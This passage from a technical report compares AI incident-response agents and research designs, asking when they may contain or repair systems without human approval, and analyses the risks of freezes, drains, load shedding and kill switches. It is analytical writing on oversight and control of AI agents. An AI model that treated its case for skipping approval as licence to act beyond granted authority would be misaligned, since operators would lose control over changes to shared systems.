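*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research design from Indiana University that comes close to the proposed policy. The system responds to intruders who move from machine to machine inside a company's network. Without human approval, it can gather information freely, and it can take reversible containment steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second AI agent has checked the reasoning. An analyst must approve irreversible actions by clicking a button. The system must also write a script to undo each action it proposes. It tries containment steps on a simulated copy of the network first, to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only server that translates internet names into addresses.

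Reversibility is one of the three tests for a holding move, but by itself it does not reliably separate holds from repairs. A corrected setting can be easy to change back, so SENTINEL-RL's rule could let some repairs through without approval. A reversibility rule also stops some holds. Vallabhaneni and colleagues class disconnecting a machine as irreversible and require approval for it, although Microsoft's software disconnects workstations without asking and can reconnect them with a click. They may have in mind the lasting effects of taking an important machine off the network, which would be a concern about harm rather than reversibility.

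The design also contradicts itself. As its architecture is described, no change to the infrastructure can happen until a human approves it, so the system couldn't contain anything alone. The experiments don't resolve this because they didn't test containment. The trained part of the system chooses among five actions, four that look things up and one that delivers a verdict. On eight days of recorded network activity that it hadn't seen in training, its verdicts had a precision of 0.91 and caught 87% of the staged attacks. The median response time of 6.3 seconds ends when a recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so it doesn't include the time the analyst takes to decide.

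A system described in June 2026 instead bases its agents' autonomy on their record. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on networking for Azure, writes about AI agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. The agents have five trust levels, from giving advice to refining their own procedures, and can reach a different level for each category of incident. To move up, they must meet targets over a minimum period, including for how often they succeed, act needlessly and are overruled by humans. If they fail too often in one category, they drop to a lower level there. The system also estimates each action's blast radius and passes anything above a limit to a human.

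Under this scheme, an agent can earn the right to make repairs without approval. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help and act unnecessarily in under 5% of cases. He also reports that none of those unnecessary actions affected customers.

These strong claims have little evidence behind them. Malik's text gives the length of the deployment only as "multiple months" and omits the number of incidents, the number of categories and the targets for promotion. The 90% applies to categories that people selected because they understood them well, so it can't show how the agents would handle an unfamiliar failure. The 5% covers only cases where nothing needed doing, so it excludes wrong repairs of real faults, the most harmful mistake in the checkout example.

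### Where each system draws the line

Of the six systems, only Defender and SENTINEL-RL divide authority by type of action, and both respond to attacks. Containment may be easier to define for attacks. An attacker usually occupies particular machines and accounts, which software can cut off one at a time, and benefits from every minute of delay. A failing service often depends on parts that thousands of customers share, so cutting one off can do more damage than the fault.

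| System | What decides whether it must ask | Acts without approval | Needs a person | Splits holds from repairs by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Severity of the incident and of the operation | Mitigations in minor incidents | Critical operations | No |
| Azure SRE Agent | The mode of the response plan, with some commands blocked | Any permitted change under an Autonomous plan | Every infrastructure change under a Review plan | No |
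| AWS DevOps Agent | Whether the action changes anything | Investigation only | Every change | No |
| Defender attack disruption | Type of move | Containing devices and accounts | Investigation, repair and restoring accounts | Yes, for attacks |
| SENTINEL-RL (research design) | Whether the action is reversible | Reversible containment, though the design is inconsistent | Irreversible actions | Partly |
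| Malik's network agents | Record in that category of incident, and blast radius | Repairs in approved categories | Other categories and actions above the limit | No |

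## Are holding moves really low-risk?

A move can pass all three tests for a holding move and still cost far more than the $100 a minute used in the checkout arithmetic, because the tests don't limit the harm it does while it is in force. Operations agents mostly work on shared systems, where that harm can reach every customer at once.

### Freezing can block a fix

A freeze is the mildest of the four moves because it changes nothing that is already running. It also blocks new releases, a common cause of outages. According to *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017), Google's reliability engineers have seen so many outages caused by releases that they now assume any new release may contain a bug.

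A freeze does harm when the change it stops was protecting someone. In the first week of December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network filters attacks on its customers' websites, was gradually rolling out a defence against a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The vulnerability had become public that week, so attackers knew about it. If an agent had seen a few extra errors and frozen the rollout, the customers still without the defence would have stayed exposed until someone lifted the freeze.

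A freeze can also block the repair. If the checkout agent stops all configuration pushes, the corrected configuration can't go out until someone lifts the freeze or makes an exception. That hardly matters when an engineer will arrive in 20 minutes to lift the freeze and deploy the correction. It matters more when several teams share one deployment system, because the freeze may hold up the fix for another team's incident.

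Freezing automation also carries risk because some automation protects the system. AWS's automatic failover stayed off for about four and a half hours in October 2025, and a real failure during that time would have gone unhandled until a person noticed it.

### Shedding and the customers it refuses

An overloaded server answers every request more slowly. Once its replies take longer than customers' programs will wait, it spends its capacity on answers that nobody receives, and the programs try again, which adds to the load. Yanacek, drawing on his work at Amazon, explains in *Using load shedding to avoid overload* that by refusing excess requests early, a server can answer the rest in time. This load shedding is safe in the sense that the refused requests would probably have failed anyway, and the others now succeed.

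Limiting traffic worked for the game Pokémon GO. According to Google's *Managing Load*, players sent far more traffic than anyone had measured before the game moved to Google's load balancers. Their phones retried failed requests at the same moments, causing spikes of 20 times the previous peak. Google's engineers moved the game onto its own group of load balancers, enlarged that group, and then limited how much traffic it would accept. Niantic, the game's maker, agreed to the limit, which gave it time to restore normal service and add capacity.

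Refusing requests when a server has spare capacity does harm with no benefit. Yanacek calls such a refusal a false positive and writes that Amazon tries to keep the rate at zero. During an overload, the harm depends on which requests the server refuses. A search engine's crawler can come back at a quieter hour, but a customer with a full basket may not. Yanacek advises favouring requests that finish a piece of work over those that start one, because refusing the last step wastes all the earlier ones. Servers must also keep answering the load balancer's health checks, or it will stop sending them traffic. An agent that improvises a flat limit, admitting one request in ten, would turn away crawlers, paying customers and perhaps health checks in equal proportion.

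Shedding also distorts the measurements that people and software use to run the service. Refusing a request takes almost no time, so a server that refuses 60% of its traffic can show an excellent median response time while the customers it accepts wait too long. An agent that checked only the median would record its hold as a success. Refusals also keep processors from getting busier, so software that adds machines when processors are busy may never add any.

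Google illustrates the worst version of this with an invented dress shop called Dressy. The shop runs in three regions, A, B and C, which each start the day with 90 requests a second. Servers refuse requests when their processors get too busy, and those in region A start refusing slightly before the others. The load balancer estimates how full each region is from its processor use per request. Refused requests use almost no processor time, so region A looks about ten times as efficient as the others and gets more traffic. It ends up with 400 requests a second and refuses most of them, while B and C sit nearly idle at 40 each. Both tools worked as designed, but nobody had examined how refusing requests would affect the load balancer. The fix is to count every refused request as a heavy load.

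In 2016 the same kind of move went wrong at YouTube. A bug in the system that keeps frequently needed data in memory left the site unable to serve videos, and responders started a load-shedding process. Walcer and colleagues recall that instead of ending the outage, this created a cascading failure, in which failed parts push their load onto the remaining parts until those fail too. The outage was global and lasted fifteen minutes.

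Walcer and colleagues don't explain how the shedding spread the failure or how much of the fifteen minutes it accounts for, but they warn that an outage is a terrible time to try a risky load-shedding process for the first time. Google has since put more work into testing its recovery methods, and they note that the testing makes some of these actions less risky. Mace also warns against unpractised tools, and adds that nobody can know a mitigation's knock-on effects in a complex system before using it for real. By that standard, shedding load is low-risk for a service that practises it, but its risk is otherwise unknown.

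### Pins age

A pin keeps software that has already proved itself. But it proved itself alongside other software that goes on changing.

In March 2022, Google engineers removed a field from a database used by the company's payment system. They had already removed every use of the field from the code, so this should have been safe. But one part of the system received releases slowly and was still running older code that used the field. Customers couldn't complete payments, and Pokémon GO had to postpone one of its community days. Walcer and colleagues blame the long gap between releases, which makes it very hard to tell whether a change is safe.

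Nobody had pinned that component on purpose, but a forgotten pin would put a system in the same position. The checkout agent could pin nine replicas to the old configuration for 20 minutes with almost no danger. If the pin were still there a month later, someone on another team could remove a setting that the old configuration needs, having checked only that the current one doesn't need it. The pinned replicas would also have missed a month of security fixes. Old software can also do harm immediately. One incident in *Failures and Fixes* began when someone accidentally deployed an old configuration, and several services that depended on it failed.

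Rollback has a related weakness, which is one reason to treat rollbacks as repairs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that returning to the last good version becomes highly risky when engineers have submitted dozens of changes since then. Rolling back removes the faulty change along with every good one that followed, which may include bug fixes and security patches. They call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a program.

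Suppose the checkout team makes 10 changes a day and a fault takes three days to appear. If the first change caused the fault, a rollback undoes 30 changes to remove one. Some companies want AI coding tools to quadruple the number of changes they make, and at that pace the same rollback would undo 120. The risk grows with both the pace of changes and the time it takes to notice a fault, so rolling back a push from ten minutes ago remains fairly safe. Pinning the checkout to a version from three days ago, instead of the one now running, sounds milder than a rollback but carries the same risk.

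### Draining and the machines that remain

A drain is safe only if the remaining machines have room for the extra traffic. In the checkout example, each replica can handle 100 requests a second, so its load in requests a second is also its percentage of capacity. The table shows the load on each replica at the current 840 requests a second and at an evening peak of 1,000.

| Replicas drained | Replicas left | Load on each at 840 a second | Load on each at 1,000 a second |
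|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 70% | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 93% | 111% |
| 4 | 8 | 105% | 125% |

The checkout can spare the three replicas with the new configuration, but draining a fourth, perhaps because it shows a few errors by chance, overloads the remaining eight by a total of 40 requests a second. If the replicas refused the excess requests, the shop would lose $600 a minute, less than the incident is costing. But if they don't shed load, they try to serve every request, and all responses slow down. When one replica gets too slow to pass its health check, the load balancer removes it, and the load on the other seven rises to 120% of their capacity. Removing another raises the load on the last six to 140%. InfoQ's *Service Level Prioritized Load Shedding* describes this spiral and notes that it can finish before automatic scaling adds machines.

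Even draining three replicas uses up nearly all of the checkout's spare capacity. Before the drain, the checkout could lose any three replicas or take on 43% more traffic without overloading. Afterwards, losing one more replica or a 7% rise in traffic would overload it.

The risk of a hold can depend on the time of day. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, one of the units into which Google divides its computing, which may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak. At the checkout's peak, the drain that was tolerable at 840 requests a second puts nine replicas at 111%. Google therefore wants software to assess each action against current conditions, including the hour, other incidents and any deployments in progress. Because a hold stays in place after that assessment, it can become dangerous without anyone taking another action,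 as when the agent drains three replicas at 5:45 p.m. and the evening rush begins at 6.

The agent may also misjudge how much spare capacity a service has. Yanacek warns that a service that sheds load can be much closer to refusing requests than its processor use suggests. If processor use is 70%, an agent may estimate that the service has 30% of its capacity to spare when it has far less.

Sometimes a drain does more harm than the fault, even when the remaining machines can carry the traffic. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds*, simulated a small data-centre network in which one link corrupted roughly one packet in 100,000. Under a large cloud provider's troubleshooting guide, operators would have switched that link off as long as at least half of the switch's upward links were healthy. The speed of the slowest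 1% of connections was 14.2 megabits per second with the faulty link on, but 3.6 with it off, because the traffic crowded onto the other links.

They then cut a second link while the first was still off. An earlier automatic system would have reacted to the new congestion by switching off the congested link or switch as well, which left the slowest connections at about 3.2. Switching the first link back on brought them to 14.2. The best response to the second failure was to release the hold from the first, which an agent can do only if it knows that the hold is there and why. The researchers chose this simplified example to show the weakness of fixed rules, which their own software is meant to replace. It shows that the mistake is possible, but not how common it is. They accept that switching off a link may be the best choice when it corrupts one packet in a hundred.

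### Cloudflare's kill switch

Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend settings that instantly switch off one problematic piece of code, so that dozens of good changes don't have to be rolled back with it. Such a switch is an appealing hold because it is narrow, quick and easy to reverse. Cloudflare had one for the rules in its firewall, the part of its network that inspects requests for attacks. On 5 December 2025, the company used the switch in a way that broke a large part of its service.

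As part of the React defence, Cloudflare's engineers were raising the firewall's inspection limit from the first 128 kilobytes of a request to 1 megabyte, so that attacks couldn't slip past it. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool just then, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.

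The engineers did this with the kill switch, which is meant to disable a misbehaving firewall rule quickly. Cloudflare had used it in several earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the established procedure. But the test tool depended on a type of rule called "execute", which tells the firewall to run another set of rules, and nobody had applied the kill switch to that type of rule before.

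The first part of the switch worked. The software skipped the rule and didn't run the test rules. Later code tried to collect the results of the "execute" rule without checking that they existed. They didn't, so the code failed, and Cloudflare's older proxy software returned an error instead of passing the request on to the customer's website.

The change went out at 8:47 a.m. UTC and reached the whole network by 8:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 8:50. They reversed the change at 9:11, and traffic was back to normal at 9:12, about 25 minutes after the trouble began. Almost every request failed for customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of rules. Those customers accounted for about 28% of the HTTP (web) traffic that Cloudflare serves.

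Cloudflare was using the switch to turn off a test tool, not to respond to an outage, so this isn't a case of a hold making an incident worse. In some ways that makes it more worrying. The engineers weren't working in an emergency, had a written procedure and had used the switch successfully before, yet they still triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years. An agent choosing the same switch at 3 a.m. would have relied on the same record of success, which didn't cover the type of rule that exposed the bug.

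The case also shows that an easy undo can give little protection. The reversal took effect in about a minute, and Cloudflare writes that it identified the problem shortly after making the change. But 21 minutes passed between declaring the incident and reversing the change, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the delay in its account. If an agent makes such a move during an incident, the new errors will appear among the old ones, and the engineer may take a while to realise that the agent caused them.

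Speed made the damage worse. Cloudflare delivered the change through a configuration system meant for urgent changes, which reaches every server within seconds. A company quoted in *Failures and Fixes* had a similar system that could push configuration everywhere in seconds, while code changes took hours or days. Its customers loved the system for security emergencies, but it also let one bad configuration cause a global outage of several services. A hold has to take effect quickly to be useful, and the quickest way to deliver one may skip the gradual rollout that would reveal a mistake while its effects were still small.

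The study also found that companies tend to test their support tools less thoroughly than their main systems. One team realised during an incident that its planned mitigation process worked well only while the service was online. Another looked for a database backup and found none, because the backups had been failing for some time and the warning emails weren't reaching the team.

After the outage, Cloudflare froze all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. Its announcement mentions no exception for security fixes.

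### A small chance of a large outage

In the basic cost model, a 20-minute hold saves $10,600 on average, and a 4% chance of losing every sale for those 20 minutes would cancel the saving. But an outage can outlast the hold that caused it. Suppose a hold causes an outage that costs $600,000, about what the shop would lose if the whole checkout were down for 48 minutes. Holds would then lose money on average if more than about 1.8% of them ($10,600 ÷ $600,000), or one in 57, caused such an outage.

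The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Average saving from the hold | It stops paying if the chance of an outage exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,600 | 1.8% |
| Approval takes 5 minutes | $2,650 | 0.4% |
| Approval takes an hour | $31,800 | 5.3% |
| The agent is only 50% sure of a real fault | $5,000 | 0.8% |
| The hold stops only 20% of the damage | $1,600 | 0.3% |
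| The outage lasts 25 minutes, like Cloudflare's, and costs $312,500 | $10,600 | 3.4% |

A hold is hardest to justify when an engineer is about to arrive, since it has little time to do enough good to outweigh its risk. The row for an hour's wait is too generous to moves whose risk grows over time. A kill switch with a hidden bug fails as soon as someone uses it, so its risk doesn't grow during the wait, but a drain gets riskier with every minute that the remaining replicas spend near their limit. If one more crash were enough to bring the checkout down, the drain would stop being worthwhile once each of the nine replicas had a 0.2% chance of crashing within the 20 minutes, which is equivalent to each replica crashing about once a week.

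Tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, also raises the confidence an agent needs before it acts. The threshold rises from 14% in the basic model to 36% with a 0.5% chance of a $600,000 outage, and to 57% with a 1% chance. The checkout agent is 90% sure, so it should still hold in both cases, but an agent that holds on every faint suspicion would lose money.

Leaving the system alone has a tail risk too. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) makes this point about the React rollout, arguing that engineers change a running system because they believe leaving it alone is riskier. Suppose the checkout incident has a 3% chance of growing into the $600,000 outage if nobody intervenes, and the hold would prevent that. The hold is then worthwhile until its own chance of causing such an outage reaches 4.8%. This matters most for a freeze, which stops a bad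 push from spreading and adds almost no load. The single price of $100 a minute did not distinguish a freeze from a drain at 93% of capacity, though their chances of disaster can differ far more than their ordinary costs.

The Cloudflare and YouTube outages are not evidence that an approval gate would help, because people chose both moves. At Cloudflare they followed the procedure, and a second person asked to approve the kill switch would probably have looked at the same procedure and the same record of success. An engineer can improve on the agent's decision only by knowing something the agent doesn't, such as that a sale starts in ten minutes.

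### How often do mitigations backfire?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the outages that mitigations caused or prolonged. Without one, we can't tell whether the real risk of a typical hold is above or below 1.8%.

The closest attempt at an answer is *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024). Nash runs the VOID, a public collection of incident reports. She searched more than 10,000 reports for terms related to automation, found 459, and narrowed them to 189 for close study. She labelled incidents where automation hindered the recovery, but her slides give no count of them. Her only figure is that people had to step in to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation. According to The VOID (2024), automation made incidents worse through floods of automatic retries, unexpected interactions between components and interference with the logs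 that engineers needed. These findings cover much more than mitigation, including load balancers and build and deployment software. The 75% is also probably too high for automation in general, because companies have little reason to write a public report about a problem that software ended by itself within seconds.

Other collections of incidents don't show how often mitigations do harm either. *Failures and Fixes* gives the cause and the mitigation for each of its 30 incidents but doesn't count the mitigations that did harm. In *Evolve or Die*, Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 100 serious failures in Google's network and found them evenly spread across types of network and across the layers that carry, control and manage traffic. That breakdown doesn't separate out the failures that began with someone's response to a smaller problem.

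Surfing Complexity's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person trying to mitigate a minor incident or unexpected behaviour in a component meant to improve reliability. Three AWS outages illustrate the idea. In 2017 an engineer's attempt to debug a slow billing system brought down the storage service S3. In 2015 healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. In 2012 the fault was in software that monitored the health of other servers.

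The conjecture is plausible, but mitigations could be very safe even if it is true. A reliable system handles ordinary failures without a major incident, so the few major incidents that remain will mostly be ones where a protection failed or someone's intervention backfired. Suppose a company's engineers make 10,000 interventions in a year and 5 of them cause major outages, out of 8 major outages in total. Interventions would then account for most of the major outages, as the conjecture predicts, but each one would have only a 0.05% chance of causing one. Estimating the risk of a hold therefore requires knowing how many holds were made, as well as how many caused major outages.

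A company would need about 170 holds in a row without an outage to be 95% confident that the true chance of a hold causing one was below 1.8%, and those holds would have to resemble the next one. Even 170 safe drains at quiet hours would prove little about a drain at the evening peak, just as Cloudflare's earlier uses of its kill switch proved little about "execute" rules. Google may be able to make a rough count, since it stores a full record of every AI Operator run.

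## Should permission follow the type of move or the risk of each action?

A drain that the checkout can tolerate in the afternoon may overload it at the evening peak. The hold/repair policy permits the drain at either time because permission depends on the type of move. Software could instead estimate the risk of each action when the agent requests it, and involve a human only if the risk is too high. A company could also forbid the agent to change anything, require approval for every change, or let the agent make any change it can undo.

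| Policy | Best argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only advises | The agent can't break anything | Even the safest step waits for a person |
| A human approves every change | A person can stop a bad action of any type | Damage continues during the wait |
| Holds need no approval, repairs do | Limits damage during the wait, and anyone can check the list | Takes no account of the situation |
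| A risk score decides for each action | Can follow the situation | Goes wrong if the data behind it is wrong |
| The agent acts freely and undoes failures | The agent can try several repairs | Some effects have no undo, and users live through the failed attempts |

### Advice only, or approval for everything

Most research systems only advise or investigate. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorted 22 systems built on language models by what each did in its tests. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two changed the system they managed. Advice cut Google's time to mitigate by 10%, but an engineer still has to wake up, read it and act on it. In the checkout example, that wait costs about $18,000.

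Requiring approval for every change saves the engineer some work but costs the same $18,000 in the model, compared with $7,400 for holding and then waiting. It also lets a person stop a bad holding move as well as a bad repair. The value of this check depends on how many bad actions the approver catches, and there is little evidence on that. Zhao and colleagues define a level of authority at which a human approves each action before the agent takes it, but none of the 22 systems had been tested at that level. AWS already sells an agent that works this way.

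### A short list of permitted moves

The hold/repair policy is one example of a fixed list. The advantage of a fixed list is that its safety doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), an agent can request only seven types of recovery action, and a small separate program checks each request before anything happens. If the program rejects a request, it returns the reason, and the agent can try again, up to three attempts in all. A confused agent can still choose the wrong action from the seven, but it can't request any other type. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule. One of its agents plans and never touches the system, another can only read from it, and a third can change it, but only with commands on an approved list.

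The best production evidence also comes from a system with a narrow list of actions. Narya, which predicts trouble with virtual machines and acts before they fail, was evaluated in a fifteen-month comparison in production. Zhao and colleagues found no other controlled production result in the literature they reviewed, and they attribute the strength of this one to the narrow set of actions and conditions. But Narya predates operations agents, and its list wasn't a list of holds, so it supports short lists in general more than this particular one.

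A list can only contain what its writers thought of. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, describes this problem for narrow interfaces, which can't express a configuration that their designers didn't anticipate. A list of forbidden commands can instead allow too much, because it tends to contain the commands that have already caused harm and can miss harmful ones that its writers didn't foresee.

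### Three risk scores for each action

Dai and colleagues built a detailed version of the risk-score policy. Their software takes a diagnosis and several candidate actions and gives each action three scores.

Blast radius is the estimated share of services that an action will disturb. The software starts from a map of which services depend on which. For each service, it adds up the links to the action's target, up to three steps away, and uses the total to estimate whether the action will disturb that service. The researchers fitted these estimates to what happened in the 60 seconds after earlier actions.

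Reversibility is the estimated chance that someone could undo the action within a time limit, based on records of earlier rollbacks.

Uncertainty measures how much five prediction models disagree. Each model learned from a different random sample of incidents and predicts whether the action will succeed, partly succeed or fail. If their predictions differ, the situation is probably unlike anything in the records.

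Each score has its own limit, and the software rejects an action that breaks any one of them. Dai and colleagues illustrate the reason with two actions that might both have a 70% chance of ending an incident:

| Action | Chance of success | Blast radius | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a database | 70% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Clear a cache | 70% | 0.10 | 0.98 |

In a system of 41 services, restarting the database would disturb about 29 of them, with a one-in-four chance of a successful undo. Clearing the cache would disturb about four. Software that ranked actions by their chance of success would not distinguish between the two. A single combined risk score would, but it could still rate an action that nobody can undo as low-risk because it disturbs few services. Separate limits on disruption and reversibility prevent this.

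The hold/repair list would require approval for both actions. A database stores state, so restarting it isn't a holding move, and clearing a cache throws away data that the system must rebuild. The score would let the agent clear the cache without approval, which is probably right at a quiet hour. But at the evening peak, an empty cache could overload the database with reads.

The blast-radius score may not catch this. The published formula uses the map of services and the action's target, but not current traffic. It would also give a restart and a drain of the same service identical scores, yet the researchers' worked example gives them different ones. The software must therefore use something more, perhaps each action's fixed risk profile. The state of the system does affect the limits and the final decision on whether to involve a human.

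To decide whether to ask the on-call engineer, the software compares the value of asking with that of the most promising action that passed all three limits. It is more likely to ask when the service is critical or the diagnosis is doubtful, and less likely when the engineer is busy. The software referred 27.8% of decisions to the engineer at half load, but only 2.8% at 80% load. That saves the engineer's attention, but engineers tend to be busiest when several things are failing at once, which is a bad time for an agent to act with almost no oversight.

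In the worked example, a network fault cuts off part of a payment service. The standard remedy is to restart the service, which risks corrupting payments in progress and disturbing six other services. The software estimates a 41% chance that a restart could be successfully undone, which gives it an irreversibility score of 0.59. The limit is 0.55, so the software rejects the restart. It drains connections instead, and the incident ends in 52 seconds. The hold/repair list would have led to the same choice, since the drain is a holding move and the restart isn't. But the restart would have passed the irreversibility limit if the estimate had been slightly higher, at 46%.

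### What the test on 41 services found

The test system was Train Ticket, a ticket-booking application built for research. The researchers injected 11 types of fault, including memory exhaustion, lost network packets and wrong clocks. Each fault hit one service. The software could take one of 12 actions, ask a human, wait, or do nothing. Four to six of the actions suited any given type of fault. The researchers ran each action in a separate copy of the system and counted it as a success if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds. The 1,664 faults produced 8,320 records, and the researchers held back 15% of them for the final test.

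The runbook in the table is the fixed list of standard remedies. A false remediation is an action that failed or made things worse.

| | Runbook | Software with three scores |
|---|---|---|
| False remediations | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Decisions passed to a human | 0% | 36.5% |
| Incidents resolved | 76.1% | 78.6% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks. The formula that the software optimises averages false remediations over all decisions, including those it passes to a human. If the reported rates are calculated the same way, the software acted on at most 63.5% of decisions and was wrong in at least 17.6% of those, hardly better than the runbook. A runbook that passed a random 36.5% of its decisions to a human would have had a false remediation rate of 11.6% by the same calculation. The share of incidents resolved also includes those that a human resolved after the software asked.

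Some evidence suggests that the three scores do more than make the software act less often. When the researchers adjusted rival methods to pass on about 34% of decisions too, the rivals had false remediation rates of 13.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for the three scores. Two of those rivals limited a single overall risk, so this comparison is also the best evidence for keeping the scores separate. The false remediation rate may understate the benefit, because it counts a corrupted database the same as a harmless failed attempt, while limits on blast radius and reversibility should block the worst failures first.

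Operators can set a target for the false remediation rate, and the researchers describe this target as a hard requirement. In the main test, the software's rate was 11.2%, above the 10% target. When the researchers tightened the target to 5%, the rate was 7.8% and the software passed on 48.2% of decisions. Their argument that the rate stays near the target assumes that past records cover the situations the software will meet, and they concede that nobody can verify this in practice.

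The software is also limited to scoring the 12 actions that the researchers defined. They note that it can't yet handle an action with a parameter, such as adding a chosen number of machines or rolling back to a chosen version. Its map of services is fixed too, so it could misjudge blast radius where services come and go within minutes.

### What simulated operators cannot show

The software learned from a history that the researchers generated, because experimenting on a live system would be unsafe. Their simulated operator usually picked a suitable action, picked one at random a quarter of the time, and asked for help more often when the load was high and the diagnosis was uncertain.

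The random choices matter a great deal because they filled the history with foolish actions and their consequences, which a model needs to learn which actions are dangerous. A real company's records contain few such actions, because engineers don't experiment with risky steps like restarting the payment database at noon. The software might therefore have the least data on the most dangerous actions. Dai and colleagues make it more cautious about actions that are rare in the records, which should help, but it would then ask a human more often than it did in the test.

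The simulation also leaves out how actions affect each other. Each action ran in its own copy of the system, which the researchers then reset, so no other engineer was changing anything and no earlier fix was still in place. An action counted as a success if its harm took longer than 60 seconds to appear, as with wrong orders that an accountant finds the next morning.

The test also can't show how the policy would work with real people. The average recovery time was 126, apparently in seconds. If that average includes the incidents passed to a human, the human must have resolved them in under six minutes on average, or the overall figure would have been higher. The checkout's engineer takes 20 minutes just to give approval. At that speed, a policy that passes a third of its decisions to a human would leave many customers waiting, unless the agent could hold the system in the meantime.

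### Acting freely with an undo

The last alternative replaces human approval with the ability to undo changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system of the same name with four agents. Two detect and diagnose the failure and have read-only access. A third makes changes, and a fourth reverses them if they don't help.

The third agent records the state of the system and then runs a plan of at most 20 commands. Afterwards it calculates the severity of the failure, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If severity is higher than it was before the plan, the fourth agent restores the recorded state; otherwise the changes stay. The software also checks whether the failure is gone, and if it isn't, the agents try another plan, up to nine times.

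This guarantees that the system is never worse after a finished attempt than it was at the start, but it allows any amount of harm during the attempt. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a drain raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and customers who arrive before the undo brings it back to 15 are exposed to the higher level.

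The researchers tested STRATUS on 13 mitigation problems, using GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, undoing each failure | 9 of 13 |

Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between three and nine is large, and a plausible explanation is that a failed repair leaves the system harder to fix. The first plan failed on 11 of the 13 problems, and STRATUS retried at least five times on more than 30% of them.

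On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, eight of them by restarting the failed programs one by one, which worked because the injected faults didn't survive a restart. Chen, Pan and colleagues warn that this may not work for lasting faults. In this report's terms, restarting was a holding move that the agent could not distinguish from a repair using its own checks.

*SREGym* is a harder test, with 90 problems and newer models. Of its four pairings of agent and model, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, ending the failure in 78.5% of runs. The researchers, several of whom also built STRATUS, attribute this to undo-and-retry, but Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached 75.6% with the same model. STRATUS with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, did worst at 40.4%, so undo doesn't make up for poor judgement.

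The researchers then added noise in the form of brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at about 76%. The researchers observed that all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, which could be noise. The noise may also have led STRATUS to undo good repairs, because an unrelated alert raises severity, but nobody tested this.

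### Could undo replace approval for repairs?

If the agent could reliably undo its repairs, that would undermine the case for requiring approval. In the checkout model, a wrong repair costs $60,000, which is far too much to justify repairing without approval. Suppose the agent could undo a wrong repair after three minutes, and the mistake cost an extra $3,000 in that time. Holding the system and repairing it immediately would then cost $3,800 on average, about half the cost of holding it and waiting for approval.

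But a wrong repair costs the full $60,000 when the undo fails, and the advantage disappears if that happens in about 16% of wrong repairs. An undo is likely to fail for the checkout's worst mistake, a "correction" that overwrites good orders, because restoring the old records doesn't recall the parcels that went to the wrong address.

Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is hard when actions affect an application's own data or the outside world. STRATUS refuses actions it can't reverse and replaces some with milder ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Its design also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. During a serious incident, a dozen engineers and several automatic systems may be changing it, and restoring an earlier state could erase their work.

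The severity check is another weak point. If a bad repair stops the alerts while the checkout records wrong prices, severity falls and nothing triggers the undo, so the changes stay even though the undo itself works.

A company could still use undo more selectively, by sorting actions by whether someone has tested how to reverse them. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose a related but broader approach, a contract that sets duties for each level of autonomy, including what evidence the agent must gather and how it must roll changes out and back. Zhao and colleagues similarly reserve their highest level for reversible actions that people have approved in advance.

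If permission depended on whether the team had tested undoing an action, some repairs would no longer need approval and some holds would. An agent could roll back the configuration on three replicas without approval if the team rehearses it every week, but it would need approval for a drain that nobody has practised. This is better than asking whether an undo exists in theory, but a tested undo doesn't show that the action itself is safe. For example, Cloudflare's kill switch was easy to reverse and still broke websites for 25 minutes.

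There is little evidence yet that companies could rely on such tests. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 systems that had worked on real or simulated operations tasks, and none had an independently assessed rollback mechanism. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

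### Using a score to veto

A fixed list is easier to check than a score. Anyone can read the list before an incident and judge whether each move is acceptable. Afterwards, an auditor needs only the log to see whether the agent stayed within the list. To check a score, the auditor needs the measurements, models and limits as they stood when the agent acted, and may find that a difference of 0.04 decided whether the action was allowed.

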